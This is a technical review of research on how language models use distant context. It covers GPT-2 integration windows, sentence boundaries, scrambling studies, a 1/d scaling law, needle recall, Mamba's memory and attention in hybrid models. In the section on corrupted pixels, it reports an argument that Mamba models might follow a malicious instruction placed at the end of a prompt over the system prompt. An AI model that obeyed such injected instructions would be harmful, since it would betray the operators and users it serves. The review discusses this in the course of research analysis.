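In the lighthouse passage, "1911" and "The" are almost equally far from "supply boat", but "1911" ends the previous sentence and "The" begins the current one. A window that depends only on distance would give the two words almost equal weight. To test whether the sentence boundary matters, Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined five randomly chosen 12-word sentences into a 60-word text without punctuation or capitals. They used only single-token words and matched the swaps so that the average change in the embedding was the same at every position.

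They then compared pairs of swaps at equal distances. In the lighthouse passage, they could compare how swapping "The" affects units at "boat" with how swapping "1911" affects units at "supply". Both distances are 2, but only the second crosses a sentence boundary. If the second swap has a smaller effect, the window shrinks at the boundary.

In GPT-2's early layers, the difference was close to zero everywhere. In later layers, it stayed near zero within sentences but rose sharply at the boundaries. The median boundary score rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12. LLaMA and RoBERTa showed a similar increase. The paper describes the boundary score as an average but writes parts of it as sums, so the rise is easier to interpret than the value itself.

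Randomly chosen sentences are unrelated, which could explain part of the drop. In ordinary paragraphs, the boundary effect was somewhat smaller but still grew with depth. The effect also appeared with sentences of 8 and 36 words, and with sequences of six-word noun phrases. Paragraph boundaries had no more effect than sentence boundaries, but the texts used in that test were written by ChatGPT and did not always change topic between paragraphs.

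Later layers therefore seem to detect sentence boundaries from the words alone. Distance still matters within a sentence, where earlier words have less influence than more recent ones.

### The untrained control

In a GPT-2 with random weights, the window was flat at every layer except for a peak at distance 0, which Skrill and Norman-Haignere attribute to the residual stream. Swapping a word 300 places back changed the units about as much as swapping the previous word. The untrained model also had no boundary effect.

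GPT-2's preference for nearby words and the changes in its windows from layer to layer must therefore come from training. Training on text also plausibly explains the shape of the windows, since the statistical dependence between English words, too, falls off with distance as a power law.

The flat window does not necessarily contradict Chowdhury's finding that the opening tokens have by far the most influence in untrained GPT-2 models, because the two analyses average differently. Chowdhury arranges scores by position in the text, whereas the window combines all pairs of words at the same distance. The first word is at distance 5 from the sixth word and 500 from the 501st, so any advantage of being first is spread along the curve. The window can therefore reveal recency bias but is poorly suited to detecting primacy bias.

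The control also covers only one architecture. GPT-2 learns its position vectors from scratch, so nothing in an untrained copy marks one word as nearer than another. ALiBi penalises distance even before training, so an untrained model that uses it should have a declining window. Wang and colleagues measured exponential decay in Mamba at initialisation. The conclusion that recency is learned therefore applies to GPT-2 but probably not to state-space models.

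### From hidden units to predictions

A change in a hidden state does not always change the prediction. Later layers may not use the units that changed, or the changes may cancel out in the logits. The scaling also starts every window at 1, so a unit that barely responds to any word counts as much as one that responds strongly.

A small change inside the model can also have a large effect on the output. If "Ilse" became "Anna", perhaps only a few units at "with" would differ noticeably, yet the most likely next word could switch from one name to the other. Averaging over units and texts would hide this.

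*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compares the same word in different contexts in GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. In all three models, the word's hidden states differed most in the middle layers and became more alike again towards the end. To estimate what each layer would predict, the study applied the model's output layer directly to the hidden states. In GPT-2, these predictions did not become more alike in the late layers, even though the hidden states did.

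Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, tested whether sentence boundaries affect a model's predictions. They had GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B predict the next word from a 100-word text, then predict it again with only the latest 1 to 20 words intact and the rest removed, shuffled or replaced. They compared the two sets of next-word probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the sets are identical. The divergence dropped sharply once the intact part reached back past the start of the current sentence, so the models relied mostly on words in the same sentence. A GPT-2 with random weights showed no such effect.

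The boundary effect was about as strong in models with up to 72 billion parameters and in 1,000-word contexts. But it nearly disappeared when Liu and Ding deleted the last punctuation mark before the predicted word. They conclude that the models rely on punctuation instead of inferring the boundary from syntax or meaning.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere found their boundary effect in text without punctuation. The two results are compatible if hidden units respond to a boundary that has little effect on the prediction of the next word. The difference in texts could also explain the results, since Liu and Ding deleted one mark from otherwise punctuated text, where a missing mark suggests that the sentence continues. Running both measurements on the same texts would show which explanation is right.

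Effects on predictions do not always fade with distance. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) replaced prepositions in texts given to OPT-1.3B, a transformer, and measured the drop in the target word's probability. The drop grew from 0.064 at distance 5 to about 0.095 at distance 60. The experiment changed several words at once, so it does not measure how far a single word's effect reaches, but it does give a reason not to infer effects on predictions from an integration window.

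Barbero and colleagues' one-word swap in Gemma 7B also tracked hidden states rather than predictions, and it used only one prompt, a paragraph about Shakespeare. Removing the opening marker, as they did in Gemma, can be very disruptive. In their own small models trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

### Recurrent networks and Mamba

The closest precursor to the word-swap study used recurrent networks, which, like Mamba, keep earlier context in a fixed-size memory. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* and split each at a comma followed by "and". They replaced everything before the split and measured how many words it took for the difference in a unit's activity between the two versions to halve. Because they swapped a whole segment, their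 timescales aren't directly comparable with GPT-2's windows.

In the upper layer of an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers, about 70% of 635 units had timescales under three words, and only about 13% had timescales above seven words. When the text was split at a full stop, most units kept almost nothing from the previous sentence.

Chien and colleagues also tested whether the slow units mattered to predictions by switching off ten units with very long timescales. The network became worse at predicting the last words of sentences, where the most context is available, but not at predicting words in general. The GPT-2 study did not include a test of this kind.

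Windows also lengthen with depth in SITHCon, a network with a biologically inspired memory, according to *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* (2026). That study scrambled the input at different scales instead of swapping words.

No one appears to have published a word-swap study of Mamba, or of Zamba2 or any other hybrid. The nearest evidence for Mamba is in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026), which recorded $\Delta_t$, the quantity that controls how much of the old memory a layer erases. In many layers of Mamba-130M, $\Delta_t$ was largest at the start of a sentence. Those layers would then erase part of what they had stored about the stove and the boat when they reached a word like "In" before "March".

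Layers 16 and 17 of the model's 24 (counting from 0) reacted much less to sentence boundaries, and Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that these layers keep information about the story as a whole. When the researchers disabled the memory in layer 17, the model could no longer repeat a number from the start of a 600-token text. But disabling layer 0 had the same effect, so the test doesn't show that layer 17 specialises in distant information.

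Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, used Mamba's internal matrices to calculate how strongly each token affects a layer's outputs. The average score was 6 to 11 times as high in the last third of the layers as in the first third. The score adds up a token's effects on its own position and all later ones, so it can't show how quickly the effect fades. It also favours early tokens, which have more positions after them. The abstract reports a strong recency bias, but the results section reports higher scores for early tokens.

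The same word-swap method could fill this gap. Running it on an untrained Mamba would show how much of the decay exists before training. In Zamba2, comparing the windows just before and after each use of the shared attention block would show how much of the slow tail comes from attention.

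## Removing or scrambling earlier text: how much distant context improves prediction

GPT-2's integration windows measure how much changing a word alters the model's hidden units, but not whether the word improves prediction. To measure that, researchers remove or scramble earlier text and check how much worse a model predicts the words that follow. They usually report the average loss or the perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

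### Early truncation and shuffling studies

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, gave an LSTM only the latest $n$ tokens of a text and increased $n$ until perplexity was within about 1% of its value with the whole text. This took about 150 tokens for newspaper articles and 250 for Wikipedia. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect, but replacing it with unrelated text raised the loss, so the network used the distant words but made little use of their order. It needed about 10 tokens of context to predict a determiner such as "the", but more than 200 to predict a rare word.

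Three years later, *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested the Routing Transformer, which could read 8,192 tokens, on books published before 1919. Perplexity stopped improving once the model had about 2,000 tokens of context. Shuffling or replacing the 6,000 tokens before those made no notable difference overall, as long as the latest 2,000 were left intact.

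Distant context did improve a few predictions. Tokens that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier became steadily easier to predict as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. In one novel, the heading "Chapter IV" came 2,300 tokens before "Chapter V". When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10.

These limits may reflect the models more than the texts. Only the top two of the Routing Transformer's 22 layers had attention heads that could pick out distant tokens by their content. As models improved, the point at which extra context stopped helping moved from about 200 tokens to 2,000, and some recent measurements show no such point within the tested range.

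### How short a context is enough

*Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the minimal context length for each prediction, which is the smallest number of most recent tokens with which the model ranks the actual next token first, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. If "Ilse" came next in the lighthouse passage, a 32-word window would leave out the only earlier mention of the name, so the model would almost certainly need a longer window.

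Vakilian and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B on six kinds of text, with 10,000 predictions per dataset. Contexts were up to 1,000 tokens long for news, Wikipedia articles and Reddit stories, and 6,000 to 7,000 tokens long for government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. The windows started at 32 tokens, and the researchers masked the earlier tokens instead of deleting them so that the rest kept their positions. In 75–80% of cases, the latest 32 to 96 tokens were enough to make the prediction. Short contexts were also usually enough in eight languages, in computer code, and in mathematical and medical texts.

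However, the sample includes only correct, confident predictions, so it omits cases in which distant text raises the right word's probability from, say, 1% to 5% without making it the most likely word. For the included predictions, the measure also ignores any improvement once the threshold is reached. Suppose the latest 32 tokens give the right word a probability of 50% and the runner-up 25%, and the full context raises the right word to 95%. The minimal context length is still 32, although the distant text lowered the loss by 0.64.

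Vakilian and colleagues also used a stricter criterion, which doesn't depend on the actual next token. The short context must give nearly the same probabilities for all possible next tokens as the full context does. For Llama-3-8B, far fewer contexts passed:

| Text | Window (latest tokens) | Enough for the actual next token | Enough for nearly the same probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 96 | 75% | 36% |
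| News | 64 | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia | 64 | 78% | 32% |

So a short context is usually enough to pick the right word, but not to reproduce the model's full set of probabilities. The last column measures the model's use of distant text, not whether good prediction requires it, because distant text can change the probabilities without improving them.

### The 1/d law

Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, measured how the benefit of earlier text changes with distance. The method takes a fixed target of 30 tokens from the middle of a document and reveals the text before it in steps: 1 token, 2, 4, and so on up to 1,024. At each step the model predicts the target twice, once with the revealed text intact and once with all of it in random order. If $\text{ppl}_c$ is the perplexity with $c$ tokens revealed, the gain per token between two steps, and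 the difference between the two versions, are

$$m(d) = \frac{\text{ppl}_{c_1}-\text{ppl}_{c_2}}{c_2-c_1}, \qquad P(d) = m_{\text{intact}}(d) - m_{\text{scrambled}}(d)$$

where $d$ is the geometric mean of $c_1$ and $c_2$. Suppose that going from 64 to 128 tokens lowers perplexity from 20 to 18.4 with intact text, and from 40 to 39.36 with scrambled text. The gains are 0.025 and 0.01 per token, so $P$ is 0.015 at a distance of about 91.

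The ten corpora contain 449 documents in seven languages. They cover English fiction, news and casual conversation, TED talks in five languages, and literary prose in Japanese and Finnish. Measured with Llama-3.1-8B, $P(d)$ fell roughly as $d^{-\alpha}$, with a mean exponent of 1.04 and a range of 0.75 to 1.31. Mistral-7B gave the same general pattern on the corpora that Barenholtz tested with both models. A power law fitted better than an exponential in all ten corpora, though only barely for casual conversation.

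An exponent of 1 has a special property. If a word at distance $d$ contributes $C/d$, all the words between distances $a$ and $b$ together contribute

$$\int_a^b \frac{C}{x}\,dx = C\ln\frac{b}{a}$$

which depends only on the ratio of the two distances. The words 10 to 100 back contribute $C\ln 10$, or about $2.3C$, and so do the words 100 to 1,000 back. A word at distance 300 contributes a tenth as much as one at distance 30, but the farther band has ten times as many words.

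For an exponent $\alpha$, each tenfold band contributes $10^{1-\alpha}$ times as much as the one before it. At 1.04, the farther band contributes 91% as much as the nearer one. When Barenholtz repeated the analysis with log-probabilities instead of perplexities, the mean exponent was 1.18, which gives 66%, so the two bands are comparable but not equal. Models are trained on log-probabilities, so 1.18 is the better exponent to compare with other measurements of loss.

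The fits also start at a distance of 10, because scrambling one or two tokens is meaningless. So they leave out the few most recent words, which may well matter more than either band.

The distance $d$ is measured from the start of the 30-token target, so the true distance to the average target token is about 15 tokens greater. This makes the decline look too gentle at short range. If a word's benefit really fell with an exponent of 1.4, a fit like Barenholtz's would give about 1.2. But the curve would also bend downward, and Barenholtz found a bent curve preferable in only two corpora, so the error may be smaller.

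### Controls and the source of the long tail

Barenholtz first checked whether the models produce a 1/d curve from any input. On random tokens, perplexity fell roughly as a power of context length, with exponents of about 1.3, even though there was nothing to learn from the order. But $P(d)$ was near zero at all distances, because scrambling a random sequence changes nothing, and it stayed near zero when the random tokens had the same frequencies as in real text. These results are a good reason to subtract the scrambled version and to be cautious about power laws in raw perplexity.

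The other controls used real biological sequences, each with a model trained for that kind of data. On DNA from human chromosome 21, $P(d)$ was about a hundredth as large as for language and did not fall steadily. Proteins had clear long-range effects, but a power law fitted them poorly, and the exponent changed from 1.07 to 0.74 when Barenholtz used a larger model. So the procedure doesn't produce a power law on all data. But the models differed as well as the data, so these controls can't show that the law is unique to language.

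Both language models are transformers, and Barenholtz leaves testing state-space models to future work. Such a test would be useful because influence in a state-space layer decays exponentially, so a 1/d curve from Mamba would be good evidence that the law comes from the text. A steeper curve would be ambiguous, since Mamba might have lost information about the distant words.

It is less clear that the benefit of distant context comes from word order. Barenholtz also shuffled the order of sentences while keeping each one intact. This removed part of the benefit from roughly the latest 100 tokens but made almost no difference beyond that. The more distant text helped because its sentences were readable, regardless of their order.

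Barenholtz also scrambled only one band of distant text and left everything nearer intact. The damage fell faster with distance than in the main measure, with an exponent of about 1.3 and a downward bend in most corpora. Barenholtz interprets the difference as a sign that distant text works as part of an ordered whole. But the main measure scrambles the whole context, which also moves nearby words away from the target. This displacement could explain some of the difference, so part of $P(d)$ at long distances may reflect damage to the nearby text.

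Barenholtz also removed one sentence at a time from English fiction and TED talks. Removing a sentence from the latest 32 tokens made the prediction worse about 90% of the time. For sentences more than 500 tokens back, this fell to 55–60%, not far above the 50% expected if removals were equally likely to help or hurt.

For sentences at the same distance, being near the start of the context made no difference in the TED talks and very little in fiction. This can be consistent with the primacy peaks in gradient attributions, because when the first sentence is removed, the second takes its place at the start, and any effect of the position itself remains.

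### Next-token entropy and context length

The entropy of the next token is the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor. A real model's average loss can't be lower than this, so researchers estimate entropy from the loss of good models. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued that entropy keeps falling as a power of context length, instead of levelling off after about 100 characters, as Claude Shannon had suggested.

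Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the average loss of four transformers on web pages, with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens. The loss was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of a plateau. It also kept falling on Wikipedia but levelled off on poetry. When they followed one model through training, its predictions improved much faster with short contexts than with long ones.

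In this study, a longer context also means a later position in the text. If long web pages become more repetitive towards the end, the loss would fall even for a model that used only the last few hundred words. Barenholtz avoids this problem by keeping the target fixed and changing only the context.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, trained small models from scratch and fitted the curve

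$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$$

where $H_n$ is the entropy given the latest $n$ tokens and $H_\infty$ is its limit. The exponent was 0.325 for TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. The curves agreed between several kinds of transformer and Mamba. At least over short distances, then, a state-space model finds the same decline as a transformer.

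The gain from one more token is the difference between neighbouring values of $H_n$, which falls as $n^{-(1+\gamma)}$. This gives exponents that can be set beside Barenholtz's, although Barenholtz subtracts the gain from scrambled text and Cagnetta and colleagues do not:

| Measure | Exponent of the gain per token | Total from 100–1,000 back, relative to 10–100 back |
|---|---|---|
| Exact 1/d law | 1 | 100% |
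| Intact minus scrambled, perplexity | 1.04 | 91% |
| Intact minus scrambled, log-probability | 1.18 | 66% |
| Entropy, Wikipedia articles | 1.27 | 54% |
| Entropy, TinyStories | 1.33 | 47% |

The last two rows are extrapolations. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the TinyStories exponent over the latest 16 tokens and the Wikipedia exponent over even fewer, and they say their tests reach only a few tens of tokens. By every estimate, though, the farther band still contributes at least about half as much as the nearer one.

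Their theory also explains why models learn long-range dependence late. The correlation between two tokens falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the distance between them. Random error in estimating it from $P$ training tokens shrinks as $1/\sqrt{P}$. A model can start to use words at distance $n$ only when the correlation is larger than the error, so the usable distance grows as $P^{1/(2\beta)}$. With the measured $\beta$ of 0.88 for TinyStories, ten times as much training text makes the usable distance about 3.7 times as long. Limited training data may therefore be part of the reason a model makes little use of distant words, even if its architecture could carry the information.

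What distant text contributes is still uncertain. It may supply specific facts, such as Ilse's name, or it may give a better idea of the text's topic or style, which would help a little with every word. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) formalises a version of the second idea, in which entropy falls slowly because some uncertainty about the text's effective grammar remains. Its formula assumes that one parameter is much larger than 1, but the fitted values are only around 1, so the data support it only tentatively.

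### How local predictions and distant benefits coexist

Vakilian and colleagues count predictions, while the entropy and 1/d studies average gains across predictions. A small group of predictions can change an average substantially, and so can many gains that are each too small to change which word the model ranks first.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. In five of them, distant text supplies a name and raises the right word's probability from 5% to 90%, which lowers the loss by 2.9 each time. In each of the other 95, distant text lowers the loss by only 0.15, for example by raising the right word's probability from 50% to 58%. The total reduction is 14.5 for the five predictions and 14.3 for the other 95. Distant text therefore lowers the average loss by 0.29, although local text would have been enough to pick the right word in as many as 95 cases.

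Longer context seems to improve prediction of real text in two ways. Scheibner and colleagues found that as the context grew, the model became almost certain of a larger share of next tokens, and its uncertainty about the rest slowly fell. The two changes contributed about equally to the fall in average entropy.

This is also why average perplexity is a poor test of long-context ability. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) instead uses LongPPL, a score that covers only tokens that depend heavily on distant text. A token counts if a reference model's loss on it is below 2 with the full context and more than 2 lower than with a short context. This means the model must give the token a probability of at least 13.5% with the full context, and that probability must be more than seven times what it is with the short context. In the example above, the five names would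 qualify and the other 95 words would not.

Distant text as a whole can improve prediction substantially even when each distant word gets a low attribution score, because the benefit is spread over many words. If 900 words each help a little with the topic, each should get a low score, and deleting any one of them should barely change the prediction.

### Whether recency bias suits the data

If a word's average usefulness falls roughly as 1/d, giving recent words more weight based on position alone should help a model predict text. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) tested this by building a fixed memory decay into transformers during training. These models learned language better than those without the decay, but were worse at predicting how long people take to read each word.

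The shape of the decay matters as well as its rate, because a single exponential can match language over a limited range and then fall far short at longer distances. Suppose influence shrinks by 1% with every token. The tokens 100 to 1,000 back then have 68% as much total influence as those 10 to 100 back, close to the 66% implied by Barenholtz's log-probability exponent. But the tokens 1,000 to 10,000 back have only about 0.01% as much as those 100 to 1,000 back, whereas a power law with the same exponent would again give 66%.

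A mixture of fast and slow decays can follow a power law over much longer distances than a single exponential can. Mamba's memory may therefore fit a power law even though each part decays exponentially, provided that training produces enough slow parts. The studies that found a few long-lasting channels among many short-lived ones suggest that such mixtures arise, but do not establish that the proportions are right.

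These measurements also cannot fully determine how much weight distant words should get, because they depend on the model used. If Llama-3.1-8B underuses distant text, the true decline could be slower than any exponent in the table implies.

Vakilian and colleagues tested a correction for cases where a bias that suits the average text is wrong for a particular question. At each step, their method compares the model's predictions from the full context with those from the latest 32 tokens. If the two differ enough, it raises the probability of the tokens that the full context made more likely. On questions about long stories, this raised Llama-3-8B's F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answers, from 24 to 32. Scores improved in all 11 combinations of model and dataset they tested.

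These gains suggest that the models had found relevant distant information but given it too little weight in their answers. The correction also makes word choice less random, which may account for some of the improvement. Raising the probability of the most likely tokens at every step, without comparing contexts, would show how much of the improvement comes from reduced randomness.

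## Recall tests in transformers, Mamba and hybrids

Predicting ordinary text seldom requires one particular distant word, so low attribution alone can't show whether the model has lost that word. In a recall test, the model gets a question that can be answered only from a fact planted earlier in the text. In the lighthouse story, fifty pages about weather and supply boats might separate that fact from the question "Who took over the lighthouse in 1911?"

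A right answer shows that the model could retrieve the name, but a wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost the name, confused it with another or failed to follow the question. Researchers usually plot accuracy against the position of the fact. The curve can be U-shaped, but it isn't an attribution profile, because a model could answer perfectly wherever the fact is and still rely almost entirely on the most recent words in ordinary text.

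A model's average loss only weakly predicts its recall. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, trained 17 transformers, state-space models and hybrids in the same way. Performance at predicting text had a correlation of 0.81 with commonsense reasoning but only 0.54 with recall. The recall correlation is imprecise because there were so few models, but it fits the evidence that few predictions depend on distant facts.

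### Lost in the middle

Nelson Liu and colleagues named the best-known recall pattern in their 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle*. They gave language models a question and up to 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was highest when it came first or last. With 20 or 30 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse with the answer in the middle than with no passages at all.

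Later studies did not always find the same U-shaped curve. Veseli and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, explained some of the disagreement by measuring input length as a share of each model's context window. The U-shape was strongest when the input took up no more than half of the window. In longer inputs, the advantage for information near the start weakened but the advantage for information near the end did not, so accuracy mainly declined with distance from the end.

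This complicates comparisons between models that read the same text. The 640-word contexts in Proietti and colleagues' study are roughly 850 tokens long, which fills about 40% of Mamba-1.4B's 2K context window but less than 1% of Llama3.2-1B's. If attribution, like recall, changes with how full the window is, some differences between the five models could come from their window sizes.

### Needle retrieval

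The simplest recall test hides one statement, the needle, in a long, irrelevant document, the haystack. Wang and colleagues ran it on Mamba-Codestral-7B, a state-space model that accepts up to 256,000 tokens, and on Mistral-7B, a transformer. Their needles contained deliberate factual errors, so the models couldn't answer from what they had learned in training. Mistral's accuracy was stable wherever the needle was. Mamba-Codestral was more accurate when the needle was near the end of the document than when it was near the beginning.

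The recency theorem would lead us to expect this, but the models differ in more than architecture, since Mamba-Codestral specialises in computer code. *Hymba* (2024) makes a better-matched comparison. It tests the Hymba model, a hybrid that runs attention heads and Mamba heads side by side in every layer, against Mamba-2 and a Llama-style transformer under the same settings. Mamba-2 again did well with needles at the end and struggled with those at the beginning or in the middle. The hybrid outperformed both. Differences in training data therefore probably don't fully explain why Mamba models miss early needles.

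### Corrupted pixels

Wang and colleagues also tested recency on images. They trained four models, including H3, an earlier state-space model, and RWKV, a related recurrent design, to classify small photographs into ten classes. Each model read a photograph as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, and an extra token at the end produced the answer. The researchers then corrupted the first or last pixels with random noise and measured accuracy.

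| Model | No noise | Last 32 | First 32 | Last 96 | First 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.674 | 0.126 | 0.658 | 0.098 | 0.647 |
| RWKV | 0.474 | 0.150 | 0.466 | 0.138 | 0.460 |
| H3 | 0.654 | 0.569 | 0.654 | 0.477 | 0.650 |
| Transformer | 0.580 | 0.535 | 0.447 | 0.431 | 0.370 |

Noise in the last 3% of the pixels left Mamba's accuracy barely above the 0.1 expected from guessing, while the same amount of noise at the start had little effect. The transformer lost more accuracy from early noise than from late noise, which Wang and colleagues connect with attention sinks.

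Mamba's drop in accuracy is too large to result only from losing the information in the noisy pixels. If the researchers flattened the images row by row, the last 32 pixels are the bottom row, which seldom determines whether a photograph shows a horse or a ship. The noise must also have disturbed what the model had gathered from the other 992 pixels. It may have outweighed that information in the memory, or it may have raised $\Delta_t$ and made the layers erase it. Recording $\Delta_t$ on the noisy pixels would help distinguish these explanations.

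The same noise cut H3's accuracy by only 13%, compared with 81% for Mamba. The theorem covers both models, so it can't explain the difference. The small effect of early noise could mean that Mamba had lost the information from the top row by the end, or that the row was never useful.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced part of each image with pixels from another class, such as "horse". The state-space models were much more likely to answer "horse" when the foreign pixels came last, while the transformer was about equally easy to mislead with foreign pixels at the start or the end. They argue that Mamba language models might follow a malicious instruction at the end of a prompt instead of the system prompt at the start. They are extrapolating from images, and a language model's training could change how it treats the system prompt and the later instruction.

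### Primacy in state-space models

Tests with lists of facts suggest that Mamba favours the start of a text, though needle tests give no sign of this. Airlangga and colleagues gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 short facts, such as "Mike likes Sara", followed by the start of one of them, and the model had to supply the last word. Recall was high for the first and last facts and lower for those in the middle. They also checked their findings on a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba.

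The two sets of results may differ because the lists of facts are much shorter than a typical haystack. Each fact is about four tokens, so the longest list has only about 500. The long-memory channels that carry the first fact can retain it over that distance. But a channel that keeps 70% of its contents over 500 tokens would keep only 0.08% over 10,000 at the same rate, so the first fact's advantage could easily disappear in a long document.

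Airlangga and colleagues then inserted random tokens between the list and the question. Recall fell for facts at every position, but most for recent ones. If every channel had the same decay factor, the extra tokens would weaken all the facts in the same proportion. The result makes more sense if recent facts depend partly on fast-decaying channels, which lose their information over the extra tokens, while early facts already depend on slow-decaying ones.

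The dip in the middle was deeper when every fact used the same verb. Airlangga and colleagues found that repetition could raise $\Delta_t$, which made the model forget faster, and they attribute the deeper dip to this. A simpler explanation that could also contribute is that "Mike loves" identifies the right fact by both subject and verb when the verbs differ, but only by subject when they are all the same.

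They also changed the memory's starting contents in one layer from zeros to random values. This improved recall of the middle facts and flattened the curve. They suggest that starting from an empty memory favours the first facts. Airlangga and colleagues also cite Morita (2025), in which S4, an older state-space model, showed strong primacy depending on the initial setting of its step size $\Delta$.

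Mamba-1.4B's disputed primacy peak appeared with Gradient × Input but not with Integrated Gradients. These recall results show that a Mamba model can favour the first items for reasons other than the attribution method, but they do not establish that it does so when predicting ordinary prose, a task that does not test recall of the opening words.

### What Mamba's memory keeps

Recall tests usually check one fact at a time, but Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole texts in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*. They ran a pretrained Mamba over texts of 4 to 256 tokens, then trained a second Mamba to reconstruct each text from the first model's final memory alone. For the 130-million-parameter model, the overlap between original and reconstruction (an F1 score, where 100 is perfect) fell from 98.6 at 4 tokens to 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256.

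Some kinds of words were lost much more often than others. In news text, reconstructions from the smallest model omitted 51% of numbers and 36% of tokens in the names of organisations, while those from the 1.4-billion-parameter model omitted 23% and 12%. Random strings of 256 numbers were almost impossible to recover from the smallest model, with a score of 0.5. In the lighthouse passage, "1911" would therefore be more likely to be lost than most of the other words, however far back it appeared.

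Hossain and colleagues link this to how often tokens appear in training. In a sample of Mamba's training data, numbers have the fewest occurrences per distinct token of any part of speech, and determiners, which the model retains best, have the most. Rare tokens are also harder to predict from the surrounding text. The second network is itself a language model, so it could restore a missing "the" from context even if the memory held no information about it.

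The study offers little evidence about how position affects recall. According to the main text, the model forgets tokens at the beginning up to six times as often as those at the end, in line with recency bias, but the figure caption reports more errors at later positions. Both could be true if they refer to different measures, because a reconstruction written from left to right can drift further from the original as it goes, but the paper doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

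Is the memory simply too small? Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, proves that it must be at some length. Suppose a model has to remember $n$ pairs of keys and values, with each value drawn at random from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Storing the values takes about

$$n\log_2 V \text{ bits}$$

so a memory of fixed size can't support a number of recalled facts that keeps growing with the text. A transformer avoids the limit because its KV cache grows.

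Mamba starts to forget at lengths far below this limit. Mamba-130M has 24 layers, each with 1,536 channels that store 16 numbers apiece, for a total of about 590,000 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 9.4 million bits. A text of 256 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains about 4,000 bits. The memory has more than 2,000 times the necessary room, but the second network still couldn't recover much of the text. The losses must come from how Mamba writes, decays and mixes the memory's contents, or from the second network's difficulty in reading them. Zhou also found recall below the theoretical limit in experiments.

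### Blocking the path from a word to the prediction

Attention knockout tests which words a model needs by cutting the connection between chosen words and the last position. In a transformer, researchers set the relevant attention weights to zero. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to the corresponding entries in Mamba's hidden attention matrices. The team cut each connection in nine consecutive layers at a time and recorded the change in the probability of the correct next word. The prompts were 672 incomplete facts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that every model completed correctly before any connections were cut.

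Cutting off the subject, "Beats Music", lowered the probability in every model, mostly when the cut covered layers somewhat past the middle. The models differed more in their use of other words. GPT-2 relied on the relation, "is owned by", in its earliest layers, and the Mamba models did so in later ones. Unlike the Mamba models, GPT-2 also depended markedly on the first token of the prompt. This counts against a general preference for the first position in Mamba, although the prompts are very short and don't test list recall.

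Endy and colleagues also sorted Mamba's channels by decay rate. Blocking the subject in only the slowest-decaying third had nearly the same effect as blocking it in all channels, while blocking it in the fastest third had almost no effect. Slow channels thus carry facts over a few tokens as well as over the hundreds in Airlangga and colleagues' lists.

When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's connection to itself in the final layers of the original Mamba, the probability of the right word rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. They don't explain this effect. Removing information shouldn't make a model almost certain of the right answer, so the knockout seems to have side effects in those layers, which is a reason for caution about the method.

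### Which layers carry recall in hybrids

A hybrid model could retrieve a distant fact through its attention layers or its recurrent layers, and disabling one type can show which the model uses. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of RecurrentGemma, which combines attention with a recurrence related to Mamba's. They hid needles at ten depths in prompts of up to 4,096 tokens. All three models scored zero when attention was disabled while they wrote their answers. Repeating the document and question in the prompt, a technique that can help recurrent models, didn't restore retrieval.

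The models could still do some tasks without attention. Jamba's score on GLUE, a set of basic language tasks, fell by only 6.6 points, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell by about 42. Michalak and Abreu report that keeping about 15% of the heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval, though Jamba's accuracy began to fall when fewer than 27 of its 32 heads per layer were active.

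They also controlled when the smaller RecurrentGemma could use attention. When it could not attend to the needle while answering, accuracy fell from 50% to 4%. When all attention was off while it read the prompt but on while it answered, accuracy was 69%, higher than in the intact model. So attention helps mainly after the model has read the question, when a query can pick out the right fact.

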